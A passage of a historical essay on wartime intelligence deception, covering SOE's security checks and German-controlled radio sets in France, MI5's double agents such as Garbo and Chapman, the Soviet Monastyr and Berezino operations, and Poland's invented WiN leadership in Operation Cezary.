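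A much better test used special messages that Gerry Morel, F Section's operations officer, agreed by word of mouth with departing agents. They were to send these messages only if they were free. The Germans could not find them in a notebook or deduce them from earlier traffic. An American operator, Byerly, dropped to Phono on 7 February, and his set began transmitting without the agreed messages. London therefore had strong evidence that the Germans controlled Phono three weeks before Antelme parachuted to it with his operator, Lionel Lee, and a courier, Madeleine Damerment.

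Lee had also agreed signals with Morel. After Lee was captured, he told the Germans to put his checks in the wrong places, which they did from 24 March. The signals staff marked each message "special check present" and found their mistake only when Morel made them look again three weeks later.

Missing signals also made Morel suspicious of Archdeacon. In May he flew over the area to speak to Pickersgill by S-phone, a radio telephone between an aircraft and the ground. This test left Goetz less time to prepare an answer than any other. The SD brought Pickersgill back from a camp for the conversation, but he attacked his guards with a broken bottle and killed two of them. Starr refused at the last moment to take his place. Morel heard an unmistakably German voice, and the drops to Archdeacon stopped.

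### Stop, test, deceive or carry on

A headquarters that doubts a set has four choices, and each had something in its favour in 1943:

- Stop using it. No more agents or weapons go to the enemy. But operators did make innocent mistakes, and silence would have abandoned a free agent and everyone who depended on him for supplies.
- Test it. This costs little if nobody has to knock on a door, but headquarters has to arrange the best signals before the agent leaves.
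- Feed it false material. If London is sure that the enemy has the set, continued traffic and supplies can keep him busy and show where he is looking. The price is real weapons, risks to aircrews, and danger to French helpers who think the network is genuine.
- Carry on. F Section had few operators and an invasion to prepare for. As Foot points out, treating every message with profound suspicion would soon have brought the traffic to a standstill.

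London could have combined these choices by keeping up the traffic with Phono, and even sending the odd container, without relying on it to receive agents. Doubts that justified sending one container instead of twelve also justified landing agents somewhere else. F Section had secure networks in the south that could have received them, and that February it dropped another organiser in the south, who then made his way north.

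Antelme had asked for a reception party because he no longer had friends in France whose addresses he could rely on. F Section agreed and ordered him to break contact with Phono as soon as he could after landing. The Germans were waiting on the field, so the order did not protect him.

F Section's second-in-command later wrote that London had kept supplying German-run networks to hide how much it knew. Foot considers this sound, and credits it with keeping the SD's attention away from new networks in Normandy. However, this defence does not cover the 17 parachutists, because F Section recognised that Phono was under German control only in mid-April 1944, more than a month after the last of them had landed. On D-Day the SD used Rousset's radio set to thank London for its deliveries, and Buckmaster replied by asking for a landing ground near Berlin.

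### Déricourt and the claim that London sacrificed Prosper

Henri Déricourt, a French airline pilot, organised F Section's secret aircraft landings in northern France. In about a year he brought in 43 people and sent out 67. He also handled agents' mail for London, much of it uncoded, and the SD photographed it, probably with his agreement. Hans Josef Kieffer, who ran the case in the Avenue Foch, testified that he had used the photographed mail when he questioned Suttill. After one landing in November 1943, the Germans followed the arrivals and caught four of them.

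Buckmaster argued that Déricourt must be innocent because no casualties could be traced to him. An SOE security officer replied that the Germans might be delaying arrests until closer to the invasion. The officer had the better argument, since a service with such a source has good reason to let his passengers go. London recalled Déricourt in February 1944. He later admitted his contacts with the SD, but a French military court acquitted him in 1948 after Bodington testified that he had authorised them. Foot says Bodington had no power to authorise them.

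Patrick Marnham's *War in the Shadows* (2020) puts Déricourt at the centre of a British plot. In Coldspur's summary of the book, Claude Dansey of MI6 took Déricourt on in 1942 knowing that the Germans had already recruited him, and London then sacrificed Prosper to support Cockade, a deception plan meant to persuade Germany that the Allies would invade France in 1943.

Suttill returned from London that spring expecting an early invasion, and brought his network an order to stand by. Coldspur asks why London would encourage this when the Chiefs of Staff had recently forbidden the French Resistance to undertake sabotage or paramilitary action. Foot suggests a misunderstanding, and says that nobody used SOE's work in France for deception "then or later". His claim about deception is too sweeping, because he goes on to describe F Section doing it in 1944. He also had almost no access to the Paris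 archives and wrote his book without much personal testimony. *‘The painful aftermath’* (Murphy, 2023) describes the complaints and legal action that followed.

The leader's son, Francis J. Suttill, has since reconstructed the arrests from French court and police files and newly released British ones. He concludes that the network was not, and could not have been, betrayed as part of a deception plan, and that nobody in Britain contributed to the speed of the round-up. He has a personal stake, but his reconstruction is persuasive because the parcel, the surveillance and the prisoners' disclosures can explain the arrests without help from London. Even if London misled his father about the invasion, that would not show that it betrayed him.

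It is harder to say what Bodington knew about Déricourt, and when. He pencilled "We know he is in contact with the Germans" on an office note dated 23 June 1943, the day before Suttill's arrest. The comment itself is undated, and Foot thinks Bodington may have added it after his visit to Paris.

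## Checking reports against events: German intelligence and its agents in Britain

SOE had little to judge its operators by except their signals. The Abwehr, which ran agents in Britain during the same years, could also compare its agents' reports with events. If an agent claimed to have blown up a factory, a German aircraft could photograph it. If he reported where bombs had fallen or where an army would land, other evidence would eventually turn up.

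These comparisons failed because nearly all the agents were working for MI5, which could also arrange much of the other evidence. Masterman (1972) stated in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, written as a secret report in 1945, that Britain "actively ran and controlled" German espionage in Britain from the fall of France until the Allies returned to France in 1944. He had chaired the committee that supervised the work, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but captured German records support him. Sharma (2015), in *A Game of Human Chess*, follows the historian Terry Crowdy in counting only four Abwehr agents whom MI5 failed to neutralise.

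### How B1A ran a double agent

After June 1940 travellers could enter Britain lawfully only through Sweden or Portugal, which made screening fairly easy. The Abwehr landed other agents by parachute or boat, but British codebreakers were reading its messages and often knew who was coming. The Germans also gave many new agents the address of an established agent to contact for help in an emergency, and that agent was almost always already under British control.

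B1A, the MI5 section that ran the double agents, acquired them in several ways. Tate (Wulf Schmidt), a parachutist, arrived as a committed Nazi and changed sides under threat. Another parachutist, Summer, refused to cooperate and spent the rest of the war in custody. But most of the agents who mattered in 1944 had joined the Abwehr intending to betray it, according to Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*. B1A nearly always failed when it tried to get the Germans to recruit agents it had chosen. Masterman suspected that German handlers insisted only on having discovered the agent themselves.

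A captured radio agent had to start transmitting quickly, since a long silence would suggest an arrest. But B1A also needed his whole story first, because he might be hiding a security check. As a compromise, it sent one message, pretended that the set had broken down, and went on questioning him. It also altered small things in the message, such as the way he wrote the date, in case one of them was a warning. This could remove a signal that an agent added under duress, but it could also remove one that he included only when free. The safecracker Eddie Chapman, for example, was to begin his messages with five Fs if he was free, and MI5 knew this only because he told his interrogators.

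Treasure, a Frenchwoman of Russian origin, was angry about the death of her dog and hid her security check from B1A while she was transmitting in the spring of 1944. She could have warned the Germans at any time in the weeks before D-Day. B1A dismissed her soon after the landings.

The Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, or double cross, met weekly from January 1941 to decide what the agents could say. Every message needed written approval. The armed services had to share the responsibility because MI5 could not reasonably decide on its own to reveal the position of an aircraft factory that the Germans might bomb the following week.

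B1A also worked to keep the information it fed the Germans plausible. If they asked an agent to look at factories in Wolverhampton, B1A sent him there, or sent someone in his place, to gather only what a nervous spy would have seen. When the Germans pressed an agent in East Anglia about troops in his district, he could mention rumours of large movements in Scotland and offer to go and look. The Germans seldom refused, which gave B1A a question it was willing to answer.

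Timing took the most planning, because an agent might need to tell the truth for years before one important lie, and he had to be in the right place to tell it. B1A might give him a job in April that would take him from Southampton to Aberdeen, so that he could send a false report from there in August. B1A often had to arrange such moves before anyone had settled the military plan that the lie would protect.

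### Feedback from decrypts and from German questions

British codebreakers could often read the radio messages in which Abwehr stations abroad forwarded agents' reports to Berlin. B1A could therefore compare what it had sent with what the stations passed on, and see whether the Germans believed it. The handlers in the Netherlands and France could only infer what the enemy believed from his replies.

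This coverage had gaps. Hamburg sent Tate's reports to Berlin by landline, so the British couldn't see how the Germans judged them. In October 1943 B1A's chief noticed that Tate had received only fourteen messages in six months, and by December the Twenty Committee was considering whether the Germans had found him out. The Germans had kept in contact with him, but Berlin did doubt him.

The questions the Germans sent were also informative. In December 1944, shortly before they attacked in the Ardennes, they asked whether two American airborne divisions near Châlons-sur-Marne were ready for combat. Earlier, the British had used an agent to test his handlers. When they heard that the Germans were preparing rockets, they had him ask cautiously whether he should leave London, reasoning that the Abwehr wouldn't let a star agent stay in a city it expected to be devastated. The answers suggested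 that an attack was not imminent and would not be much worse than earlier bombing. The test was sensible, but it depended on the Abwehr knowing what the weapons could do.

### Why cross-checking the agents was useless

Comparing agents' reports was of no use to the Germans because their sources in Britain were not independent. The Twenty Committee checked the reports against one another before sending them, removed glaring contradictions, and made sure they were not suspiciously alike. A German analyst who compared two reports would find roughly as much agreement as he expected from two honest observers.

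Decrypts also allowed the British to fit the agents' reports to the Germans' other information. After D-Day, American officers copied the system in France, where they ran Juan Frutos, a captured Abwehr agent in Cherbourg. They edited one of his invented sources "to dovetail perfectly with information the Germans were already known to have", according to their own history of the case, quoted in *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* (Cowden, 2014). The spread of such agents across France convinced the Germans that they had enough there, so they concentrated on servicing their existing network.

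Frutos's messages had an obvious weakness. The committee that approved his material was so cautious that he had to explain why he couldn't report ship and troop movements that were in plain sight, and his messages became longer and more evasive. Antelme had recognised Norman's captors by similar evasions, but Frutos's handlers praised him and sent more detailed questions.

For years the British wrongly assumed that the Germans had other agents in Britain who could expose a lie, and Masterman thought they had missed opportunities as a result. They once ran an agent badly on purpose, so that the Germans would recognise him as controlled and trust the other double agents by comparison. He made crude blunders, but the Germans still believed him.

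Events that contradicted a report did little harm to an agent's credibility either. B1A's agents repeatedly helped suggest that the Allies were about to invade Norway, and B1A expected each of them to lose credibility when no invasion came, but this usually didn't happen. The Germans could suppose that the agent had exaggerated, that the Allies had changed their plans, or that he had honestly reported dummy landing craft. Each of these was easier to believe than that a man with years of accurate reports behind him had been deceiving them throughout. Loyal agents also make false predictions, so a false prediction is weak evidence that an agent is under enemy control.

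### Garbo

In Madrid in early 1941, Juan Pujol, a Spaniard, offered to spy for the British, who turned him away. He then offered his services to the Abwehr, which told him to go to England. He went to Lisbon instead and used a guidebook, a map and library books to write reports about Britain, which he had never seen. His handlers in Madrid knew too little about Britain to notice odd mistakes such as his claim that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine.

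British codebreakers did notice that a German agent was sending false reports. He had invented a convoy from Liverpool to Malta, for example, and the Germans prepared to attack it. The British identified him and brought him to London in April 1942, where he became a double agent with the code name Garbo.

Garbo and his case officer, Tomás Harris, went on to invent more than two dozen sub-agents. Masterman came to think that imaginary agents were generally the best for deception. They could live wherever B1A needed an observer, they could not confess or boast, and Garbo could blame them for a mistake without damaging his own reputation. To explain why the Liverpool sub-agent had not reported the fleet that invaded North Africa, B1A gave him a fatal illness and put a death notice in a local newspaper, where a German who checked would have found it.

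For D-Day, Garbo was to send a genuine warning too late for the Germans to use. An imaginary sub-agent who worked in an army canteen had supposedly deserted to bring him the news that troops had left their camp with cold rations and sick bags. With Allied headquarters' permission, Garbo's operator called Madrid at three in the morning on 6 June 1944, but nobody answered. Madrid took the message later that morning, when the invasion was already under way. Garbo could then complain that German negligence had wasted his warning, and because the warning was genuine, checking it against events would have counted in his favour.

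Just after midnight on 9 June he sent the message that this reputation was meant to support. He claimed that Normandy was a diversion and that the Allies were holding a large army in south-east England for the main landing near Calais. He cited a supposed source in the Cabinet Office for the figure of seventy-five divisions in Britain. The transmission lasted 122 minutes.

Several historians whom Coldspur quotes find it incredible that nobody in Madrid asked how a spy could transmit for so long without being caught. German direction-finding teams had caught many SOE operators in France, and SOE told its operators to transmit for less than five minutes. David Kahn thinks the long transmission time impressed the Germans because it suggested that Garbo was taking an enormous risk.

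British direction-finding was poor, however, so the clue was weaker than it looks. In a test that spring, Garbo's transmitter was on the air for 29 hours between 13 March and 14 April before anyone sent out the mobile units. He was imitating British Army radio procedure, as the Germans had told him to, and bearings from the fixed stations were 50 to 60 miles out. A real spy might have gone undetected for some time. But the Abwehr could not have known this, and Coldspur blames B1A for risking the whole deception with such a long message.

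### What the message changed

On 10 June the German command halted the 1st SS Panzer Division, which was under orders to move from Belgium to Normandy. Roger Hesketh, who planned much of the deception, attributed the halt to Garbo's message. A summary of it had reached Hitler's headquarters the evening before. An official British paper reproduced by History Commons claimed that the Germans had fought the battle of Normandy "largely on the basis of the information supplied by two agents".

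David Kenyon, whom Coldspur also quotes, is more cautious. The Abwehr's belief in a report doesn't show that the high command believed it or changed its plans because of it. The staff had other reports pointing towards Calais, and many German officers already expected a landing there because it was the shortest crossing. Garbo's message may have tipped the decision about one division, but nobody can separate its effect from what the Germans already thought. There is a much stronger case that the agents as a group sustained the belief in a second army. According to the same British paper, interrogations suggested that officers including General Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, still thought the divisions had been real.

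The Allies never landed near Calais. Madrid nevertheless recommended Garbo for the Iron Cross on 17 June, and in December it was still urging Berlin to award it for his "extraordinary successes". The Germans had an easy explanation, which was that the Allies had done so well in Normandy that they no longer needed to land anywhere else. The same kind of explanation had preserved German trust in the agents who reported on Norway.

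### The faked explosion at Hatfield

Chapman was in prison on Jersey when the Germans occupied the island. He volunteered to spy for them after his release, and they trained him for a year to sabotage the de Havilland works at Hatfield, which made the Mosquito bomber. MI5 was expecting him when he parachuted into Cambridgeshire on 16 December 1942, and he gave himself up.

MI5's *Eddie Chapman* describes how MI5 and Chapman faked the attack. Chapman visited the factory with an MI5 officer and worked out how he would have attacked it, so that he could answer questions about it later. On the night of 29 January 1943, camouflage experts made the power plant look as if a large bomb had gone off inside it. They built wrecked transformers from wood and papier-mâché, covered buildings with sheets painted to look like broken walls and roofs, and scattered rubble. The scene deceived even the factory's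 own staff. MI5 planted a story about a factory explosion in the *Daily Express*, and Chapman reported his success by radio.

The Germans could apparently check Chapman's report against a newspaper and the view from the air, but MI5 had arranged all three. An aerial photograph would not have depended on Chapman's word, but it would still have shown a scene staged by MI5, which controlled him. MI5 doesn't say whether a German aircraft ever took one, so the Abwehr may have accepted the attack based on the message and the newspaper alone. A drop in Mosquito production would have been much harder to fake, but also much harder for the Germans to measure.

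Chapman returned to the Germans through Portugal, and they gave him the Iron Cross. Before they sent him back to England in June 1944, a psychologist questioned him at length and was satisfied. Chapman had been inside the factory and planned an attack on it, so he could describe the building and the plan from memory.

### The flying bombs and the radio transmitters

The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft with an explosive warhead. The Germans began launching it against London in June 1944 and asked their agents where and when each one landed. The agents had to answer, since a spy in London could hardly fail to notice the explosions. They could not lie about hits on well-known places such as St Paul's Cathedral, because the Germans would soon hear of those through other channels.

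British officials saw that most of the bombs were falling two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. They wanted the agents to dwell on explosions in the north and west and say little about the south and east, so that the Germans would conclude they were firing too far and shorten the range. Ministers rejected the plan because they objected to taking responsibility for where the bombs fell. The Chiefs of Staff persisted, and in mid-August they won approval for a version that mainly aimed to confirm the Germans' belief that they needn't lengthen the range. Launches from France ended about two weeks later.

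The Germans had a way to check their agents' reports. According to Plane Historia, a popular aviation site, some V-1s carried a radio transmitter that switched on during the flight. German stations could take bearings on its signals, which MI5 did not control, and work out roughly where the bomb came down.

In his memoir, *Most Secret War* (1978), R. V. Jones, who headed scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, described how the Germans used this information. Allied troops overran the launching regiment's headquarters and found a map of London. It showed the explosions that agents had reported, which clustered in the centre and to the west, and the positions obtained from the transmitters, which were mainly in the south. According to Jones, a German report on the discrepancy concluded that the agents were particularly reliable, so the direction-finding must be wrong.

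Masterman supports part of this account. He also mentions a captured map on which agents' reports for a fortnight put the average point of impact near Charing Cross, in central London. The German comment, the most striking part, depends on Jones's account. If he reported it correctly, the officers had a good independent check on the agents' reports but trusted the reports over it. Their distrust of the bearings was not absurd, given how badly the British fixed stations had located Garbo's set that spring. But they should have tested both sources, perhaps by asking the agents about a few bombs whose positions the Germans had measured with particular care.

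Most of the evidence suggests that the deception did not change where the bombs fell. Evans and Delaney (2018), in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, mapped the impacts from British records and found that the average point was 5.6 km south of Tower Bridge, the likely target. This was an error of less than 4% of the range, which the guidance system could have produced by itself. German missile officers said that they never changed their aim. The bombs were also falling short from the start, before the agents had time to influence them. According to *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British official history, 73 reached Greater London in the first full attack, on 15 and 16 June, and more than two-thirds of those fell south of the river.

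Evans and Delaney conclude that deception did not significantly alter where the V-1s fell. It may still have stopped the Germans from correcting their error. They would have left their aim unchanged if the agents had persuaded them that no correction was necessary, but also if the officers were content to hit London anywhere, and the records don't show which was true.

The agents reported the true locations of V-2 hits in central London, but gave the times when other rockets had fallen five to eight miles short. The Germans could calculate when each rocket arrived, so they would match the central hit to a rocket that had fallen short. Between 20 January and 17 February 1945 the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week. Masterman credits the deception, and an eastward shift is consistent with that. But he inferred this from the results and doesn't cite a German order to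 shorten the range.

### Why the Abwehr did not detect control

Some Germans suspected the agents. Berlin believed that the British controlled the whole group of parachutists to which Tate belonged. Major Boeckel, who had trained them in Hamburg, said after the war that he had stayed in contact with Tate despite warnings. In Paris, the officer who handled Brutus, a Polish double agent, thought that the British might have turned him.

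Such doubts had little effect largely because of the handlers' career interests. Any Abwehr officer could recruit and run his own agents, and his standing, and probably his income, depended on them. When Berlin questioned an agent, his handler was usually his chief defender. Officers in Lisbon or Madrid also risked losing a comfortable life, and some who pressed their doubts were sent to the Russian front. Masterman saw a milder form of the same attachment in B1A, whose case officers became obsessed with their own agents, but there the head of the section could overrule them.

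Weak central evaluation made this worse. Handlers knew their agents' histories but had a reason to protect them. Senior officers had less reason to do so, but they saw only summaries and might not learn which agent had supplied the information. Nobody was well placed to notice that an agent's excuses had changed or that he had stayed on the air too long. The Germans also had too few reconnaissance flights over southern England in 1944, which left them too dependent on agents.

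Abwehr officers who wanted Hitler to lose may have protected the false agents deliberately, but this probably doesn't explain the whole failure. According to a CIA review of Anthony Cave Brown's *Bodyguard of Lies*, the service did give significant support to the German resistance. But its head, Admiral Canaris, reportedly told a subordinate, Johnny Jebsen, that he didn't care if the British controlled every agent in Britain, as long as he could tell the high command that he had agents reporting. That remark suggests a manager protecting his department more than a saboteur. Canaris lost his post in February 1944, and the SS then took over the Abwehr. Garbo's greatest success came four months later, under officers who had no wish to help the Allies.

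British skill mattered, especially in keeping so many invented lives consistent, but it was not enough. B1A made serious mistakes that the Germans overlooked. Masterman attributed much of the success to extraordinary luck: Britain was an island cut off from the Continent, the agents fell into British hands, and decrypts showed what the Germans believed. He warned that the next war would not offer the same combination.

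### Bryden's claim that the Abwehr knew

The Canadian writer John Bryden argues in *Fighting to Lose* (2014) that the Abwehr's leaders knew the British were controlling its agents and went along with it because Canaris was secretly helping the Allies. He criticizes historians for accepting Masterman's account uncritically.

Bryden is right that Masterman was describing his own success, and at least one Abwehr officer, Jebsen, certainly knew that the British were running double agents. He was in touch with the British and knew enough about Tricycle, a Yugoslav double agent, to expose the whole system. The Germans arrested him at the end of April 1944, tortured him and killed him. MI5 learned after the war that he had told his interrogators nothing. If his superiors had already known the secret, it is hard to see why the British had so much to fear from his interrogation, or why the Germans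 still trusted Tricycle afterwards.

Masterman had considered whether the Germans were exploiting the double agents for their own ends. He answered that the agents had done the Germans a great deal of harm and no good. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Germany was benefiting from the agents, but it doesn't answer Bryden, in whose account Canaris wanted Germany to lose.

The Germans' private messages are better evidence against him. On 29 December 1944, Madrid urged Berlin to award Garbo the Iron Cross, saying that he was risking his life, had gone into hiding away from his wife and children, and had complete confidence in the Führer. It even suggested enrolling him retrospectively in the Spanish division that had fought in Russia, so that he would qualify for the medal. By then Canaris had been out of office for ten months, and officers who knew Garbo was a fraud would have had no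 reason to go to this trouble.

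## Sending people to look: invented resistance groups in Russia and Poland

The Germans judged their agents in Britain almost entirely from across the Channel. A handler who doubts an agent's radio reports can also send somebody to meet him and inspect his surroundings, or ask exiles who know him to vouch for him. Soviet and Polish security services defeated both checks by inventing entire resistance groups that envoys could visit and exiles would recognise.

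The Trust was a sham monarchist underground that the Soviet secret police set up in the early 1920s to mislead Western intelligence services. *How to Defeat the USSR?* (Dryblak, 2025) describes how Richard Wraga, who took over the eastern desk of Polish military intelligence in late 1931, studied the file on the affair. An earlier head of the desk had acquired a forged mobilisation plan for a Soviet rifle division. Wraga examined every source for what he called "inspiration", which included both false information and accurate information that an opponent supplied in a context chosen to produce a particular conclusion. His articles of 1947 to 1950 led Western services to discuss the Trust. While he was publishing them, the Polish secret police began to use the Trust's method against the CIA.

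### Monastyr and the monarchists of Moscow

The Soviets had already used an invented resistance group against Germany. Operation Monastyr ("Monastery") began in 1941, when the NKVD, the Soviet security police, made up an underground organization called Prestol ("Throne"). Its supposed members were nobles, former tsarist officers and priests who wanted German help against the Soviet government. Danilenko (2025), in *Misinforming the enemy (strategic disinformation) during the Great Patriotic War*, describes the operation using Soviet files and the memoirs of Pavel Sudoplatov, who supervised it, and seldom questions either source.

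According to Danilenko, the NKVD prepared a political programme, seals, headed paper and membership lists with forged signatures for Prestol. *Pravda* reported that monarchists were sabotaging the railways, and NKVD officers staged the incidents. German analysts read the Soviet press closely, so the articles were a way to convince them that Prestol existed.

Prestol's envoy was Alexander Demyanov, who came from a noble family and had known German businessmen before the war, some of whom secretly worked for the Abwehr. On 17 February 1942 he crossed the front near Vyazma in peasant clothes. He had eaten almost nothing for three days so that he would look as if he had been hiding in the woods. He carried Prestol's papers, including a map of nonexistent partisan bases.

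Abwehr and SD officers questioned Demyanov at the headquarters of Army Group Centre. They tested his knowledge of Moscow and put him under physical and psychological pressure, for which the NKVD had prepared him with mock interrogations. But Demyanov really was a nobleman from Moscow with German acquaintances, so he could answer most questions about himself truthfully, and his answers could not show whether Prestol existed.

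On 25 February, eight days after Demyanov crossed, an Abwehr officer reported that German sources confirmed Demyanov's account of the group. Danilenko doesn't identify those sources. If they were Soviet newspapers, or informants repeating them, the NKVD had written the information that seemed to confirm his account.

The dates of what followed are uncertain. Danilenko writes that the Germans trained Demyanov in Warsaw from March to August 1942 and then dropped him back into Soviet territory. In other accounts, he crossed to the Germans in December 1941 and returned to Moscow about three months later. Danilenko also claims that Demyanov secretly kept Moscow informed from the German school, but admits that the sources don't show how. It is better established that the Germans accepted a Soviet plant, trained him and sent him home as their agent.

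The NKVD cleared each of Demyanov's reports with the Soviet General Staff. About four-fifths of the content was true and either already known to the Germans or easy for them to check, and the rest was false. Each report also included one distinctive detail that the Germans could verify elsewhere, such as a concert for officers in Gorky Park. On 15 October 1942, he reported that the headquarters of the South-Western Front had moved to Kamyshin, and that the reserves gathering at Stalingrad were too weak for a counter-attack. A reconnaissance aircraft could confirm the move but not the strength of the reserves. The counter-attack came five weeks later and surrounded the German Sixth Army.

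The Germans also sent people, and the NKVD fitted out flats in Moscow and other cities to receive them. Its officers held meetings there, posing as Prestol members. Demyanov's own flat became a trap for visiting German agents. The NKVD turned some of the agents it captured, so an agent who came to check on Demyanov could end up backing his false reports. Erich Sobach, a radio operator, and Ivan Shalaev, a courier, were both turned and helped to send the Germans false reports. By 1944 the NKVD controlled five German radio sets.

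The effect of the reports on the fighting is hard to judge. Sudoplatov claimed that Demyanov gave the Germans an accurate warning of a Soviet offensive near Rzhev in November 1942, to draw their attention away from Stalingrad. The historian David Glantz disputes this. He thinks the Rzhev offensive was a serious attack that failed, and that calling it a diversion afterwards protected its commander, Georgy Zhukov, from blame.

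### Was Demyanov "Max"?

Sudoplatov's version also requires Demyanov's reports to have reached the top of the German army. Danilenko states that the Germans knew Demyanov as Max. Reinhard Gehlen, who headed the German army's intelligence staff for the eastern front, certainly relied on a source called Max. But the reports he received under that name came through Richard Kauder, an Austrian of Jewish birth who worked for the Abwehr under the name Klatt.

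Kauder ran his own office, which at one stage had more than thirty staff, according to the commentary on a transcribed MI5 file, *kv 2 1495 kauder klatt*. The encyclopedia article *Richard Kauder* names Ira Longin as his main agent and records that Abwehr officers argued during the war about whether Kauder was working for the Soviets, or perhaps even the British.

British codebreakers read some of the Max messages and concluded that the Germans had a spy in Stalin's high command. They warned Stalin, but the messages continued, so either the Soviets could not find the leak or they were responsible for it. After the war, investigators concluded that Longin had been under Soviet control. They were less sure about his associate, General Turkul, and never established where Kauder's own loyalty lay. A second transcribed file, *kv 2 1496 kauder klatt*, shows that in November 1946 an MI5 officer,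 Joan Chenhalls, was still arguing against releasing "such an able, young and successful agent".

There were most likely two separate channels. Demyanov reported by radio from Soviet territory, and Kauder forwarded what he received from Longin. If the Soviets were behind both, later writers could easily have credited Demyanov with everything that the Germans labelled Max. But Gehlen's trust in Kauder's messages is not evidence that he trusted Demyanov's. Any German officer who compared the two channels may have been comparing two Soviet products.

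### Scherhorn's lost soldiers

In the summer of 1944 the Red Army destroyed most of Army Group Centre in Belarus. Stalin ordered the NKVD to expand Monastyr into a new operation, Berezino, so that the Germans would waste commandos, aircraft and supplies on rescuing troops who did not exist. On 18 August, Demyanov reported that a German unit of at least regimental size was hiding in the forest, with too many wounded and too little ammunition to break out.

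Ridley, in *The Secret War Between Hitler and Stalin*, shows how much of this was true. The Red Army had surrounded some 1,800 German soldiers near the Berezina river. German headquarters knew about them but did not know that only 200 had survived, as prisoners. One prisoner, Lieutenant Colonel Heinrich Scherhorn, agreed to play the commander. Headquarters could look him up and find a real officer of suitable rank who had been in the right place.

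Accounts differ on how Colonel Worgitzky, an intelligence chief at the army group, reacted to the report. Ridley says Worgitzky judged it probably reliable after long thought. In another version, he suspected a radio playback and refused to risk his men, but Gehlen overruled him. The high command then gave the rescue to Otto Skorzeny, who led Germany's best-known commando unit.

Skorzeny described the attempt in his memoirs, reproduced in Weapons and Warfare's *Heinrich Gerhard Scherhorn*. He organised four teams of five men, each with a radio, and disguised them as Soviet soldiers. The men shaved their heads, stopped washing and learned to smoke coarse Russian tobacco.

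The first team dropped at the end of August. It reported a bad landing under machine-gun fire, and then its message broke off. The third team never made contact. But on the sixth night after its drop, the second team answered its call signal with the right password and a secret word meant to show that its operator was not a prisoner, and reported that it had found Scherhorn. The next evening Scherhorn himself spoke by radio to thank his rescuers.

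Unlike SOE's Dutch section, Skorzeny's headquarters looked for the security check and found it, but the Soviets already held the team. Karl Kleinjung, a German communist who helped receive the parachutists, said that men in battered German uniforms welcomed them and led them to Scherhorn's tent. The NKVD arrested the parachutists after the meeting and made them report that all was well. Unlike F Section's Pickersgill, Scherhorn was cooperating with his captors, so hearing from him in person told the headquarters little.

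The fourth team reported for a few days and then went silent. Three weeks later it walked back into the German lines on the Lithuanian border without losing a man. Its leader, Sergeant R., spoke perfect Russian and had entered a Soviet officers' mess. But he had lost his way and then radio contact, so headquarters could not tell him where Scherhorn was supposed to be. The only envoys who said they had seen Scherhorn were ones who had not come back.

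According to Ridley, Skorzeny became suspicious and sent eight more men, unconnected with the rescue, to check that the group existed. The NKVD caught all of them and added them to the deception. In his own account, Skorzeny says his precaution was the secret word. He began to doubt that the word had been enough after he learned more about Soviet methods in captivity.

### The evacuation that never happened

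The Germans proposed flying out the wounded, which the NKVD could not easily fake. Kleinjung said this would have exposed the whole operation. Skorzeny dropped a technician to supervise a landing strip, and two transport aircraft set out. In Kleinjung's account, the NKVD staged a night battle around the field as the planes arrived and switched off the runway lights just as one pilot was about to land. Skorzeny heard by radio that the Soviets had discovered the strip and that their gunfire had made it unusable.

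He then suggested that the group march 250 kilometres north to a region of lakes, which would freeze hard enough in December for aircraft to land. Scherhorn agreed. The columns set off in November and reported covering 30 to 40 kilometres a week, so the march would take roughly two months.

The messages contained the kind of bad news that real troops would send: supplies had fallen in the wrong place, a drop was cancelled because Soviet soldiers were near, and the first doctor had broken both legs on landing and later died. In February 1945 they reported that Skorzeny's first team, missing since August, had joined the march. The news cheered Skorzeny, but it also gave him reason to ask how five men had lived for half a year without contact and then found a moving column in a forest.

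By then the front was so far west that German aircraft could make at most one flight a week, and at the end of February they ran out of fuel for the flights. Gehlen took over the operation that month and treated it as a matter of prestige. On 23 March, Hitler promoted Scherhorn to colonel and awarded him the Knight's Cross. In early May, Berlin radioed that it regretted it could no longer help.

Most figures for the operation come from the Soviet side. The Soviet security service counted 25 captured agents and intelligence officers, 13 radio sets, 225 packs of supplies and more than two million roubles. Ridley gives 39 flights, 22 lost agents and exactly 2,258,330 roubles. Phil Zimmer, a writer on military history, takes his totals from Robert Stephan, a former CIA counterintelligence specialist. Stephan's figures for prisoners, radios and packs match the Soviet ones, so they probably repeat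 the Soviet count rather than confirm it.

Skorzeny's memoir is a better check, although he wrote it from memory and not from flight records. He mentions three lost teams of five, two doctors, a technician and operators for nine extra radio sets, which comes to at least 27 people. The lost teams carried three more sets, for a total of 12. Both totals are close to the Soviet ones. He also remembered a supply flight every second or third night. At that rate, the aircraft would have made their 39th flight between early December and early January, which fits reasonably well with the fuel shortage that followed.

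### The Fifth Command in Poland

The Germans had mainly sent their own people into Russia. The Polish secret police also sent people to the West, and relied on honest exiles to recommend them.

Freedom and Independence, known by its Polish initials WiN, was the largest underground organisation in postwar Poland, with some 30,000 members in the winter of 1945 to 1946. By the end of 1947 the secret police had broken up four successive leaderships. In 1948 the Ministry of Public Security invented a fifth leadership. *70. rocznica zakończenia operacji „Cezary”* (Frydrych-Dominiak, 2022) attributes the idea, which became Operation Cezary, to Henryk Wendrowski, a ministry officer.

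The Fifth Command's leader was known as Kos, or "Blackbird". Siewierski, reviewing Piotr Lipiński's *Kroków siedem do końca*, gives his full name as J. J. Kowalski and calls him completely fictional. Wendrowski and two colleagues all used the pseudonym. The organisation's manager, Stefan Sieńko, had a genuine past in the resistance, having been deputy head of the Fourth Command's information department before the police recruited him.

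Sieńko was valuable because he knew Józef Maciołek, who had escaped to the West in 1946 and led WiN's delegation abroad. According to Dąbrowski's *Zaplątani w operację „Cezary”*, Maciołek had been Sieńko's wartime commander, was related to him and treated him like a son. He reached agreements with British intelligence, the CIA and the US Defense Department, and set up branches in several Western cities.

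Maciołek could reliably vouch for Sieńko's identity and wartime record, but he had not been in Poland to see what Sieńko had been doing since the arrests of 1947. The CIA could have questioned Maciołek for weeks, even on a polygraph, and learned only that he was sincere. It later had a related problem with Curveball, whom it knew through a German service that restricted access to him.

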